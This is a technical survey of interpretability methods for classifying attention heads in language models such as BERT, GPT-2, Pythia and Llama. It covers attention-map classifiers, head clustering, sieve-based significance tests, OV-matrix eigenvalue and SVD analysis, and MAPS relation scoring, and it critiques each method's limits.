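*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) derives its templates from measured attention patterns instead of a researcher's expectations. It takes the heads that score highest on similarity to human brain activity and records how strongly each one attends to each of seven elements in eight kinds of sequence, averaged over 25 trials. The resulting profiles formed two clusters, one for heads that attend to repeated elements and one for heads that attend to new ones, and the average profile of each cluster became a template.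 A head in any model counts as an instance of a template if its profile has a correlation above 0.50 with that template. When the study clustered the heads of 17 models independently, a profile like the novelty template was among the three largest clusters in all 17, and one like the repetition template was in 13. The threshold is arbitrary, and the profiles can only show differences that those eight kinds of sequence bring out.

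## Classifying attention maps with trained classifiers, clustering and statistical tests

A template works only if someone can specify exactly which cells a head should attend to. Researchers have also sorted heads by training a classifier on hand-labelled attention patterns, by measuring how similar heads are to one another, and by testing whether a head favours a loosely defined set of tokens. They developed these methods between 2019 and 2021, mostly on BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, so its tokens attend in both directions and its attention patterns fill the whole square, whereas GPT-2's fill only the lower left half. BERT's input also includes a special token at the start and a separator after each passage. The base version has 144 heads, as many as GPT-2 small. The BERT papers usually call an attention pattern an attention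 map.

### Classifying maps by their shape

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) noticed that a few attention-map shapes recur across BERT's heads, and defined five classes. A *vertical* map has bright columns because every token attends to the same few tokens, almost always special tokens. A *diagonal* map shows attention to the previous or next token, and a *vertical + diagonal* map combines the two patterns. A *block* map appears when the input has two sentences and each token attends to tokens in its own sentence. The *heterogeneous* class covers all other maps.

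They labelled about 400 maps by hand, 30% of them vertical, and used them to train an image classifier with eight convolutional layers. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that is lowered by both misses and false alarms, was 0.86 on the labelled set. They don't mention a separate test set, so accuracy on new maps may be lower. They then ran the classifier on up to 1,000 inputs for each of seven language tasks, using a copy of BERT trained further on each task. The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% to 61%, and they treat it as an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators. These are shares of maps rather than heads, because the classifier labels one head on one input, and the same head may fall into a different class on the next input.

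Kovaleva and colleagues plot the shares of the other classes without printing them. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, ran the same code again and did print the numbers. The table gives percentages for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), rating how similar two sentences are (STS-B), and judging the sentiment of a single sentence (SST-2). The number before each arrow is for ordinary attention. (They also tested RTE and QNLI, but the ordinary-attention figures for those two tasks agree in four of five classes, which looks like a copying error.)

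| Class | MRPC | STS-B | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vertical | 31.8 → 13.0 | 35.5 → 13.6 | 17.6 → 14.6 |
| diagonal | 10.2 → 17.4 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 6.1 → 11.5 |
| vertical + diagonal | 14.9 → 3.6 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 |
| block | 3.4 → 25.5 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 38.5 → 33.8 |
| heterogeneous | 39.8 → 40.4 | 50.4 → 39.4 | 37.8 → 39.4 |

These shares are rough. For MRPC, Kovaleva and colleagues found 32% heterogeneous maps, against 39.8% here. For SST-2, 38.5% of the maps count as block although each input contains only one sentence, presumably because the network gives that label to any broad, even patch of attention.

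The number after each arrow is for effective attention, the part of the pattern that affects the head's output. Value vectors have only 64 numbers each, so in a text of more than 64 tokens some changes to the attention weights make no difference to that output. Suppose two tokens have the same value vector and receive weights of 0.6 and 0.2. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4 would give the same output, and these are the effective weights. SVD of the matrix of value vectors finds every direction in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Subtracting the components of each row of the pattern along those directions leaves the effective attention. On the two-sentence tasks the vertical share falls by more than half, so much of the attention behind the vertical maps seems to have no effect on the output. The rise in block maps is harder to trust, because effective weights can be negative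 or greater than 1 and the classifier's training set contained no maps with such weights.

*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) found the same five shapes when it measured how much attention each position gets. When it instead measured how much each input word contributes to a head, vertical and diagonal heads looked much like heterogeneous ones, and only the block shape remained, up to layer 4. By the middle layers, each token's vector already contains information from its neighbours, so attending to a position is not the same as using the word at that position.

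The classes also don't show which heads the model needs. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) applied the same classifier to heads that survive pruning and found almost no correlation (0.015) between surviving and having a heterogeneous pattern. Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar result for two heads that link words by their semantic roles, such as an emotion and the person who feels it. Disabling either head, by making it attend equally to all tokens, did not lower accuracy on any task.

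### Measuring distances between heads

Clustering does not require labelled examples, but it does require a way to measure how different two heads are. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, compare the rows of the two heads' attention patterns. If $A^h_i$ is the row of head $h$ for token $i$, the distance between heads $h$ and $h'$ is

$$d(h,h')=\sum_i \mathrm{JS}\big(A^h_i,\,A^{h'}_i\big),$$

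summed over all tokens in the data. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}.$$

It is 0 if the two heads attend identically and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if they attend to entirely different tokens.

Clark and colleagues then used multidimensional scaling to place the 144 heads on a plane so that the distances between points matched these distances as closely as possible. They saw several clear groups, often of heads that shared a behavior they had already identified, such as attending to the next token. Heads in the same layer also tended to lie close together. This surprised them, because other researchers had improved translation models by encouraging heads to differ. They suggest that BERT may have learned redundant heads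 because its training randomly sets some attention weights to zero.

Special tokens offer another possible explanation. Over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator. If two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on it and the remaining 0.1 on different words, their divergence is only 0.07, a tenth of the maximum, even though they have nothing else in common. Early layers favour the starting token and late layers favour full stops and commas, so this effect would make heads in the same layer look especially similar. Clark and colleagues argue that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. In a head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separator barely affect BERT's predictions. The separator is therefore BERT's version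 of an attention sink, and a distance measure that gives sinks less weight might have grouped the heads differently.

The divergence also does not account for the distance between token positions. A head that attends only to the previous token and a head that attends only to the one before that are as far apart as two heads can be, although most people would call both local.

Clark and colleagues grouped heads by eye. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) instead clustered the 384 heads of BERT-large into four types: diagonal, vertical, dense (broad attention over long distances) and a mixture of dense and vertical. Three or five clusters were also stable, but people could not tell the resulting patterns apart, so the choice of four depended partly on what people can distinguish. Later studies also had to choose how finely to group heads. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) divides the heads of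 two protein language models into three clusters with k-means, which requires the number of clusters in advance, and *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* set a distance at which to stop merging groups.

### Testing heads against grammar

Clark and colleagues test whether a head follows grammar by using its attention to predict grammatical links between words. For each word, the prediction is the other word that receives the most attention from it, excluding special tokens. They check the predictions against newspaper text in which linguists have linked each word to the word it depends on. Because BERT splits some words into several tokens, they sum the attention to a word's tokens and average the attention from them.

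Grammatically related words are often adjacent, so a head's high accuracy alone would be weak evidence that it tracks a grammatical relation. Clark and colleagues therefore compare each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that works best for each relation.

| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| determiner to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
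| direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| preposition to its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| particle to its verb ("give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| all relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The particle head has the highest accuracy, but the direct-object head is much better evidence of grammar because it beats its baseline by 47 points. No head does well on all relations. Clark and colleagues also trained a parser that combines the attention weights of all 144 heads with standard word vectors. It linked 77% of words correctly, against 58% for a parser that used word vectors and distances without attention, so BERT's heads together capture a good deal of syntax. They also tested coreference, and one head linked a noun or pronoun to an earlier mention of the same thing 65% of the time, compared with 52% for picking the nearest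 mention with the same main word.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, turned a similar comparison into explicit rules. They studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French, focusing on the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. They call a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time. They call a head syntactic if it finds a given syntactic relation with an accuracy "at least 10% higher" than the best fixed position. They don't say whether this means percentage points or a proportion. On film subtitles, the best head for finding a verb's adverb scores 38% against a baseline of 33%, which is 15% higher but only 5 points, so it qualifies only if they mean a proportion.

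They found the rare-word head differently, by estimating how much each head contributes to the model's predictions. In every model, one head in the first layer stood out, and it attended to the least frequent words. In the subtitle model, it attended most to the rarest token of the sentence 66% of the time and to one of the two rarest 83% of the time, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words.

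Training data affects how well a head fits its label. For finding a verb's subject, the best head in the English–Russian model scored 45% when trained on a standard translation dataset and 77% when trained on subtitles, while the baseline rose only from 35% to 45%. Voita and colleagues suspect this is because subtitles contain far more "I" and "you", so the choice of Russian verb form depends more on the subject. They also gradually removed heads while continuing to train the encoder. With 17 of its 48 heads left, the model still had every role they had identified, but when they removed more, some positional heads took on the role of tracking syntax as well.

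### The sieve test

By 2021 each study had its own score and cut-off. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) proposed one procedure for all roles. For each role they define a sieve, the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to from a given token. The local sieve contains the token itself and those at most two positions away. The syntactic sieve contains the words that a parser links to the current one, the block sieve contains the words of the same sentence, and the delimiter sieve contains the special tokens.

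They then compare the average attention per token inside the sieve with the average over the whole input. Since the weights in a row sum to 1, the average over $n$ tokens is $1/n$, and for a sieve $S_i$ the sieve bias of token $i$ becomes

$$\beta_i=\frac{n}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i}A_{ij}.$$

A head that attends equally to every token scores 1. With 100 tokens and a sieve of five tokens, a head that puts 0.3 of its attention in the sieve scores $100\times0.3/5=6$. The score puts small and large sieves on a common scale, which the raw share of attention would not.

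Each input yields one score for each head and role, and Pande and colleagues use 1,000 inputs per task. The null hypothesis is that the head's mean score over all possible inputs is at most 3. They chose 3 because the scores averaged about 2.8 over all heads and roles, and they rounded up. If $\bar\beta$ is the mean of the $N$ scores and $s$ their standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\bar\beta-3}{s/\sqrt N}.$$

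The head gets the role if $z$ exceeds 1.645, which corresponds to a one-tailed p-value below 0.05. If the scores have a standard deviation of 8, $s/\sqrt N$ is about 0.25. A mean of 3.5 then gives $z=1.98$, which is enough for the role, but a mean of 3.4 gives $z=1.58$, which is too low even though the mean is above 3. Pande and colleagues test each role separately, so a head can have several roles or none.

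Many heads had more than one role. Averaged over four tasks, 73% of heads were delimiter heads and 9% had no role. Between 42% and 89% of syntactic heads, depending on the task, were also local. Pande and colleagues show the overlaps in diagrams but don't give a total for heads with several roles. When they split the roles into nine finer ones, one middle-layer head had eight of them.

This overlap needs careful interpretation because the test compares heads with uniform attention. A head that always attends to the next word will beat uniform attention on any relation that often holds between neighbours, so it can be classified as syntactic without tracking grammar. Clark's and Voita's baselines guard against this. Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap to related words being close together, and report correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 between local and syntactic scores.

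The significance test also rarely changes the result. It differs from simply checking whether the average score exceeds 3 only when the p-value lies between 0.05 and 0.5, and just 1.8% of all p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95. With 1,000 inputs, the classification depends almost entirely on the choice of 3 as the threshold. A head can also pass the test without performing its role consistently. For example, a head that scores 40 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest passes, because its mean of 4 and standard deviation of 12 give $z=2.6$.

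Block heads seem unable to reach a threshold of 3. If an input has two sentences and every token attends only to its own sentence, tokens in a sentence of length $n_1$ score $n/n_1$, and the average over all tokens is 2, however the text is divided. The special tokens raise this only slightly in inputs of ordinary length. Yet Pande and colleagues report block heads on all three of their two-sentence tasks. Perhaps their code counts the padding added to short inputs, which would increase $n$ and raise the scores for every role.

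### Attention maps of decoder models

Most current language models are decoders like GPT-2, which attend only to earlier tokens. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) make the largest attempt to cluster the attention maps of such models, using the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code. They treat the attention pattern on 256 tokens as an image, hide half of it, and train a network to reconstruct the hidden part. To do this, the network has to learn what attention patterns usually look like. It summarizes each pattern internally as 512 numbers, and they cluster these summaries. They take the logarithm of the attention weights before training, because without it a few heavily attended tokens dominated the image and the network failed to reconstruct the hidden parts.

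They collected up to 211 million patterns per model, too many to cluster together, so they clustered each head's patterns separately, about 110,000 at a time. The clusters therefore show how one head's behavior varies between inputs, but they don't sort heads into types, since a cluster in one head has no defined relation to a cluster in another. Many heads had several distinct patterns, particularly in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, which is another reason not to label a head from one example.

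Some of the shapes, such as vertical stripes and diagonals, are familiar from BERT. Katzy and colleagues compare one diagonal pattern to an induction head, but its attention falls mostly on the few preceding tokens, which fits a local head at least as well. They also found nested squares that they had not seen described before. When they fed the model random tokens, the squares vanished, so the pattern appears to depend on the structure of the code, though nobody yet knows what these heads do. The clustering did not group similar squares of different sizes, because the network summarises each image as a whole.

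Katzy and colleagues used the clusters to predict whether the model's completions were correct. The predictions were 55% to 60% accurate for variable names and just over 70% accurate for line endings, compared with 50% for guessing. When a few of the heads that most influenced these predictions were switched off, the model gave up to 271 more correct answers in 2,000 trials, but switching off hundreds made every answer wrong.

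*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) also trains classifiers on attention maps, but to classify texts rather than heads. It uses convolutional networks and Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, and the texts are ones the model can recite from its training data. It pools the heads of each layer, so its results don't distinguish individual heads. Unlike Kovaleva and colleagues, it uses the classifier's errors to test the classes themselves. With an existing scheme of four classes, three of them for memorised texts, the F1 score on the worst class was only 64.7%. With three classes (texts the model can guess from the prompt, texts it recalls, and texts it has not memorised), it was 89.0%. Fewer classes are easier to tell apart, but the difference remains when the scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 100, which gives 53 for the four-class scheme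 and 84 for the three-class one. One could test a list of head types in the same way. If a classifier keeps confusing two types even with plenty of labelled examples, attention patterns may not support the distinction.

Researchers have also applied hypothesis tests to other models. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) tests whether a head in the image model CLIP responds equally to pictures with and without animals. *The Anxiety of Influence* tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small for the proposed role of registering repeated tokens. It divides the significance level by 144 because testing that many heads at 0.05 would produce about seven false positives. Four heads passed, but further controls showed that one of them, head 3.0, attends strongly to all earlier text, whether or not it contains a repeat. Its low p-value therefore ruled out chance but did not establish that it registers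 repeats. The study also reports that none of 10,000 random groups of four heads was as selective as these four, but this adds no evidence because it had picked the four for being the most selective in the model.

### What each method needs and what it can find

A classifier doesn't require anyone to define the shapes exactly, but it needs labelled maps, and people can only label shapes they have already noticed. Anything new goes into a class like "heterogeneous", which held between a third and three-fifths of the maps in Kovaleva's data. Clustering can reveal a pattern nobody was looking for, such as the squares in StarCoder2, but someone still has to work out what it means, and the clusters reflect only the differences that the chosen distance metric captures. A statistical test needs a hypothesis that specifies the relevant tokens. It cannot suggest a new role, but it is the only one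 of these methods that can give a clear negative answer about a particular role, and it can assign several roles to the same head.

The methods can also disagree about simple heads. For example, one BERT head might always attend to the previous token and another to the next. Kovaleva's classifier would label both diagonal, and Pande's test would label both local and possibly syntactic as well. Voita's rule would classify both as positional but record different positions, while Clark's distance would rate them as completely dissimilar.

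## Reading what a head writes from its output-value matrix

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head draws on but not what it does with them. For that, researchers turn to the OV matrix, which they can study without running the model by working out what the head would write if it attended to a given word. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, with one column of 768 numbers for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The product

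$$T = W_U\,(W_O W_V)\,W_E$$

has a row and a column for every token. Its entry $T_{ts}$ is the amount that the head would add to the logit of token $t$ if it attended only to token $s$. With about 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so nobody reads it directly, and researchers have to summarise it.

The formula leaves out layer normalisation and anything later layers do with the head's output. It also assumes that the residual stream at the attended position contains only the token's embedding, which is a poor assumption deep in the model.

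### The eigenvalue test for copying

Elhage and colleagues used this matrix to measure copying with a single number. An eigenvector of $T$ is a weighted mixture of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself, and the multiple is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture strengthens the same mixture in the logits, as copying should. If it is negative, attending to the mixture weakens it. The copying score is

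$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Some eigenvalues may be complex numbers, but these come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. There is no need to build the full matrix, because its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of the 64 by 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and compare three possible heads:

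$$I=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad -I .$$

The head with matrix $I$ copies whatever it attends to. With matrix $P$, attending to A raises the logit of B, attending to B raises that of C, and attending to C raises that of A. The head with matrix $-I$ lowers the logit of the token it attends to. All three matrices have singular values all equal to 1, because none of them changes the length of any vector. The copying scores of $I$, $P$ and $-I$ are 1, 0 and −1 respectively. The eigenvalues of $P$ are 1 and $-\tfrac12 \pm 0.87i$, which sum to 0, and their absolute values sum to 3, so its score is 0/3.

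Singular values alone therefore can't distinguish copying from shifting or suppressing, but comparing the singular vectors can. The eigenvalues of a matrix sum to the total of its diagonal entries, which also equals $\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot v_k)$. A component adds to this total to the extent that its write direction $u_k$ points the same way as its read direction $v_k$. For $P$, one can take A, B and C as the read directions and B, C and A as the corresponding write directions, so each pair is perpendicular and adds nothing.

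A high score does not guarantee that the head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 1, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. But when the head attends to the second token, it raises the first token's logit by 2 and lowers the second's by 1. It favours the first token whichever token it attends to. The score summarises the whole vocabulary, so finding out whether a head copies names, for example, requires looking at the entries for names.

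### Singular vectors as lists of words

Applying SVD to the OV matrix breaks $T$ into pieces that people can read:

$$T=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(W_U u_k)\,(v_k^\top W_E).$$

The vector $W_U u_k$ contains one number for each token in the vocabulary, and sorting the tokens by that number gives a list of those the component promotes most. The opposite write direction, $-u_k$, gives a second list. In 2022 researchers applied this method to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and others soon adopted it.

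Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, builds on their results to describe the OV matrix as a store of keys and values. The keys are the read directions scaled by their singular values, and the values are the write directions. Every key matches the input to some degree, so the store returns a combination of values rather than a single entry, as a database would. A negative match subtracts the value. Molina also notes that a vector perpendicular to all the keys produces no output, which would let a head leave the residual stream unchanged. In GPT-2 this is only approximately right, because the bias on the value vectors makes each head add a constant vector whatever it attends to.

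In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, many of the lists have an obvious subject, and the lists from one head are often related. Head 22.10 has components for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Head 19.5 has lists about the law, with separate ones for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. The components of head 22.8 are about places, except for one about computer operating systems. Head 22.3 has no common theme, although its individual lists are clear, and one of its components has fire at one end and ice at the other. A head's first component usually has very common words at one end and very rare ones at the other, rather than a clear subject.

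Other heads are much harder to read. In head 22.2, a few lists contain punctuation and most have no visible pattern. Readable lists become rarer towards the start of the model, and by about layer 5 most lists are meaningless to a human. The readable ones there often concern the form of words, such as adverbs in "-ly" or fragments of split words. Within a head, the lists tend to become less readable after about the thirtieth component. These are impressions from browsing, because the researchers counted readable lists only for the MLP matrices. They found that random matrices gave no readable lists, so projecting onto the vocabulary does not create the themes by itself.

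They also tested whether a component has the effect its list suggests. On a prompt that strongly called for "fire", removing the fire component of head 22.3 lowered the word's log-probability much more than removing other components of the same head. Removing a component about ice raised the log-probability of "fire". But removing one component rarely changed which word the model produced, which the researchers attributed to many layers doing similar work.

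Readers of the original write-up objected that singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. The researchers replied that the values in their example decay steadily and are reasonably far apart, though even a steady decay leaves small gaps near the end of the list. Readers also objected that SVD returns at most 64 directions per head, while a model may represent many more features than that in overlapping directions. The researchers agreed, and suggested that a singular vector might then represent an average of related features. They also accepted that the method can't find anything the model represents nonlinearly.

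The theme in a readable word list may reflect little more than which words occur together in text. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique from information retrieval, also produces themed word lists, by applying SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. The removal experiment is better evidence than the lists, but it covered only a few components. One reader asked what would happen if someone removed every unreadable component and kept the rest, or did the reverse. The researchers hadn't tried this test, which would show how much of what a head does is accounted for by its readable components.

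People who follow this recipe also usually read only the write side of each component, which gives the subject of the output but not its relation to the input. Suppose one component reads "France" and writes "France", and another reads "France" and writes the opposite of "France". Their write directions give the same two lists, but swapped. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, the lists alone cannot show which component copies "France" and which suppresses it. Elhelo and Geva (2024) make essentially this criticism in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* and go back to the full matrix $T$.

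### Scoring heads for named relations

Their method, MAPS, starts from a relation such as "country to capital" and a set $D_R$ of word pairs that express it, such as (Bulgaria, Sofia) and (Chile, Santiago). For each pair $(s,t)$, it looks up column $s$ of $T$ and checks whether $t$ is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most. The relation score is the share of pairs that pass:

$$\phi_R=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the top } k \text{ entries of column } s\,\big].$$

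The GPT-2 data contain 43 countries with their capitals, so a head that promotes the right capital for 20 of them scores 0.47. MAPS tests for suppression by using the $k$ lowest entries instead.

Elhelo and Geva apply this to six models and 20 relations.

| Category | Relations |
|---|---|
| algorithmic | copying; copying names; word to first letter; word to last letter; year to following year |
| knowledge | country to capital; country to language; object to its class (tiger, animal); product to company (Xbox, Microsoft); job to workplace (chef, kitchen) |
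| linguistic | adjective to comparative; adjective to superlative; noun to pronoun; verb to past tense; word to antonym; word to synonym; word to homophone; word to compound (wall, wallpaper) |
| translation | English to French; English to Spanish |

They set $k$ to 1 for the two copying relations and to 10 for the others. For the Llama-3.1 models they use 3 and 25, because a larger vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more ways to write the same word. A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. They first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP, because heads in later layers don't read raw embeddings. The exception is Llama-3.1 70B, where skipping this step worked better.

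A threshold of 15% sounds low, so they ran the same procedure on random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as those in real OV matrices. In five of the models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, five passed, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads. The comparison isn't exact, because the random matrices had full rank and real OV matrices don't, but the difference is large.

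#### Do the scores match what heads do on text?

Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's actual output promoted "London". When they made each head in Llama-3.1 8B attend only to the last word, this measurement correlated with the score from the weights at above 0.7 for most relations. With normal attention, the correlation often stayed above 0.7, but for "word to last letter" it dropped from 0.67 to 0.36.

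Head 8.11 of GPT-2 small shows why a score computed from a head's weights can differ from the head's behavior on a prompt. Its weights give it a score of 0.88 for copying names. On "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted the name in only 23% of cases, but it did so in 92% of cases on a prompt that listed names being repeated. The OV matrix shows what a head does with a name once it attends to one, and in the first prompt the head probably attended elsewhere.

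They then removed heads by setting their outputs to zero at the last position of the prompt, and measured accuracy on questions that needed the relation. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives results for Pythia 12B.

| Relation | Heads scoring 15% or more | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
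| country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| year to following year | 22 | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| copying names | 23 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| adjective to comparative | 28 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The damage from removing heads is fairly specific. Accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 0.9 without the country-to-capital heads. The result for the comparative heads is less clear, since removing them also lowered accuracy on control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63.

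The experiment removed heads in order of rank, including any with a score above zero, up to a limit of 150. This is many more heads than the 15% threshold selects, so the experiment supports the ranking more than the threshold. Copying in Llama-3.1 8B is an extreme case. Only two heads pass the threshold, yet removing the top 150 lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.06, while removing random heads made no difference. Many heads that each copy a few tokens seem to do most of the copying together, and a list of "copying heads" based on the threshold would omit almost all of them.

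The results in Llama-3.1 70B were mixed. Removing 205 heads reduced name-copying accuracy from 0.99 to 0.05, but removing 133 heads for country to language reduced accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.90, and removing 154 for noun to pronoun had no effect. The model may have other ways of answering, such as through its MLPs, so a head can have the right matrix for a relation even if the model doesn't depend on that head.

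#### Heads with several relations

MAPS identified all three name movers in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, and both negative name movers through the suppression score. It also classified 21 other heads as copying names, including six that Wang and colleagues had listed as backups. When Elhelo and Geva made these additional heads attend to a name, their outputs had a correlation of 0.94 with the scores computed from the weights, so most of them probably copy names but have little to do with the IOI task.

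All five known heads also scored for other relations, which is common. Among the heads that implement at least one relation or its suppression, the share with relations from more than one category is 38% in GPT-2 XL, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. The share is generally lower in larger models, perhaps because they have room for more specialised heads. Llama-3.1 8B is an exception, since it also has 11% but is about the size of the smaller Pythia model. Elhelo and Geva suggest that its low share is due to its grouped attention, in which several heads share one value matrix. Heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or one promotes what another suppresses.

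The number of relations a head matches may overstate its number of functions. With $k=10$, a head that responds to "France" by promoting anything French could match both the capital and the language relations. These two belong to the same category, so this overlap doesn't affect the percentages above, but similar overlaps could exist between categories. Testing twenty relations can reveal that a head has several functions but can't show that it has only one, since it may have others that those relations don't cover.

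For heads whose function nobody has guessed, MAPS has a second mode. It finds the tokens that the OV matrix amplifies most, measured by

$$\frac{\lVert W_O W_V\, e_s\rVert}{\lVert e_s\rVert},$$

where $e_s$ is the embedding of token $s$. In terms of the SVD, these are the tokens that line up best with the strongest read directions. Dividing by the length of the embedding matters, because tokens with long embeddings would otherwise dominate. For each of the 30 most amplified tokens, MAPS lists the five tokens that the head promotes most, and GPT-4o then looks for a pattern in these lists.

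GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and in 60% to 96% of those in the middle and upper layers. For example, head 26.2 of GPT-2 XL maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship", and head 16.1 of Pythia 6.9B completes fragments such as "inhib" to "inhibition". Human judges checked a sample and agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time on whether there was a pattern. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o reported a pattern that the judges couldn't see, so the 62% is probably somewhat too high.

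Both modes find only functions that can be expressed as pairs of tokens. They miss heads that handle positions or idioms, and they find little in the early layers, whose output feeds later layers more than the prediction. A head that passes an internal signal to another head, as the inhibition heads in the IOI circuit do, could play an important role and still have an unreadable $T$.

### Successor heads and copy-suppression heads

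Researchers have defined two roles largely by what the OV matrix does to the attended token. A successor head promotes the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday". Gould and colleagues (2024) searched for this relation in all the heads of several language models, also passing embeddings through the first MLP before applying the OV matrix. In the three-token example, an ideal successor head has the matrix $P$, so its copying score is 0. This holds exactly for the days of the week, which start again after Sunday. A sequence that doesn't repeat, such as years, gives a matrix with only zero eigenvalues, so the score is undefined (zero divided by zero). The eigenvalue test can therefore show that a head is not mainly a copier, but identifying it as a successor head requires testing it on an explicit list of pairs.

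The "year to following year" relation in MAPS is such a list. In GPT-2 XL, 47 heads pass the threshold and the best scores 0.95, and in Pythia 12B one head gets every year right. But the test only requires the next year to be among the top ten tokens, so a head that promotes any nearby year could pass. Head 15.3 of Pythia 6.9B connects people and events with dates ("Roosevelt" with 1943, "Confederate" with 1863), and for "1861" its top five tokens are 1861, 1863, 1860, 1864 and 1870. 1862 isn't among them but could easily be in the top ten. Accuracy drops to zero in the removal experiment, but this doesn't show that the heads select the next year, because the model can't name that year without heads that write years. Setting $k$ to 1, as MAPS does for copying, would separate heads that map a year to the next one from heads that only write dates.

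In the same model, head 16.11 maps a unit of time to the next larger unit, such as "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". The tokens it amplifies most are all words for periods of time, and testing with a list of day names or numbers would not have found it.

Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the token they attend to. Their ideal matrix is $-I$, with a copying score of −1. The best-known example is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI task. McDougall and colleagues (2024) studied it on many kinds of text and concluded that it suppresses copying in general, and that its behavior on the IOI task is one instance of this role. In their account, the head attends to an earlier token when the model is already about to repeat that token, and then lowers its logit. The OV matrix shows the lowering of the logit, but identifying when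 it happens requires studying what the head attends to.

In the MAPS results, between 20% and 36% of the classified heads suppress at least one relation, and one head in Pythia 12B suppresses all the names tested. When heads attend to the name, the suppression scores have a correlation of 0.99 with their output in both GPT-2 XL and Pythia 12B. With normal attention, the correlation falls to 0.72 in both models.

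### Heads that promote facts or copies

Copy suppression is relevant to a dispute about how models resolve conflicts between learned facts and statements in the prompt. A typical prompt in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives "the official language of Australia is Indonesian" as a redefinition, then repeats the sentence without its last word. The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". Earlier work had found heads that shift the output towards the factual answer, including 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small. One explanation was that these heads suppress statements that conflict with facts the model has learned. The other was that they suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true.

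Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention that these two heads pay to the false word by a factor $\alpha$ and counted correct answers over 10,000 prompts:

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 1 (unchanged) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct answers | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

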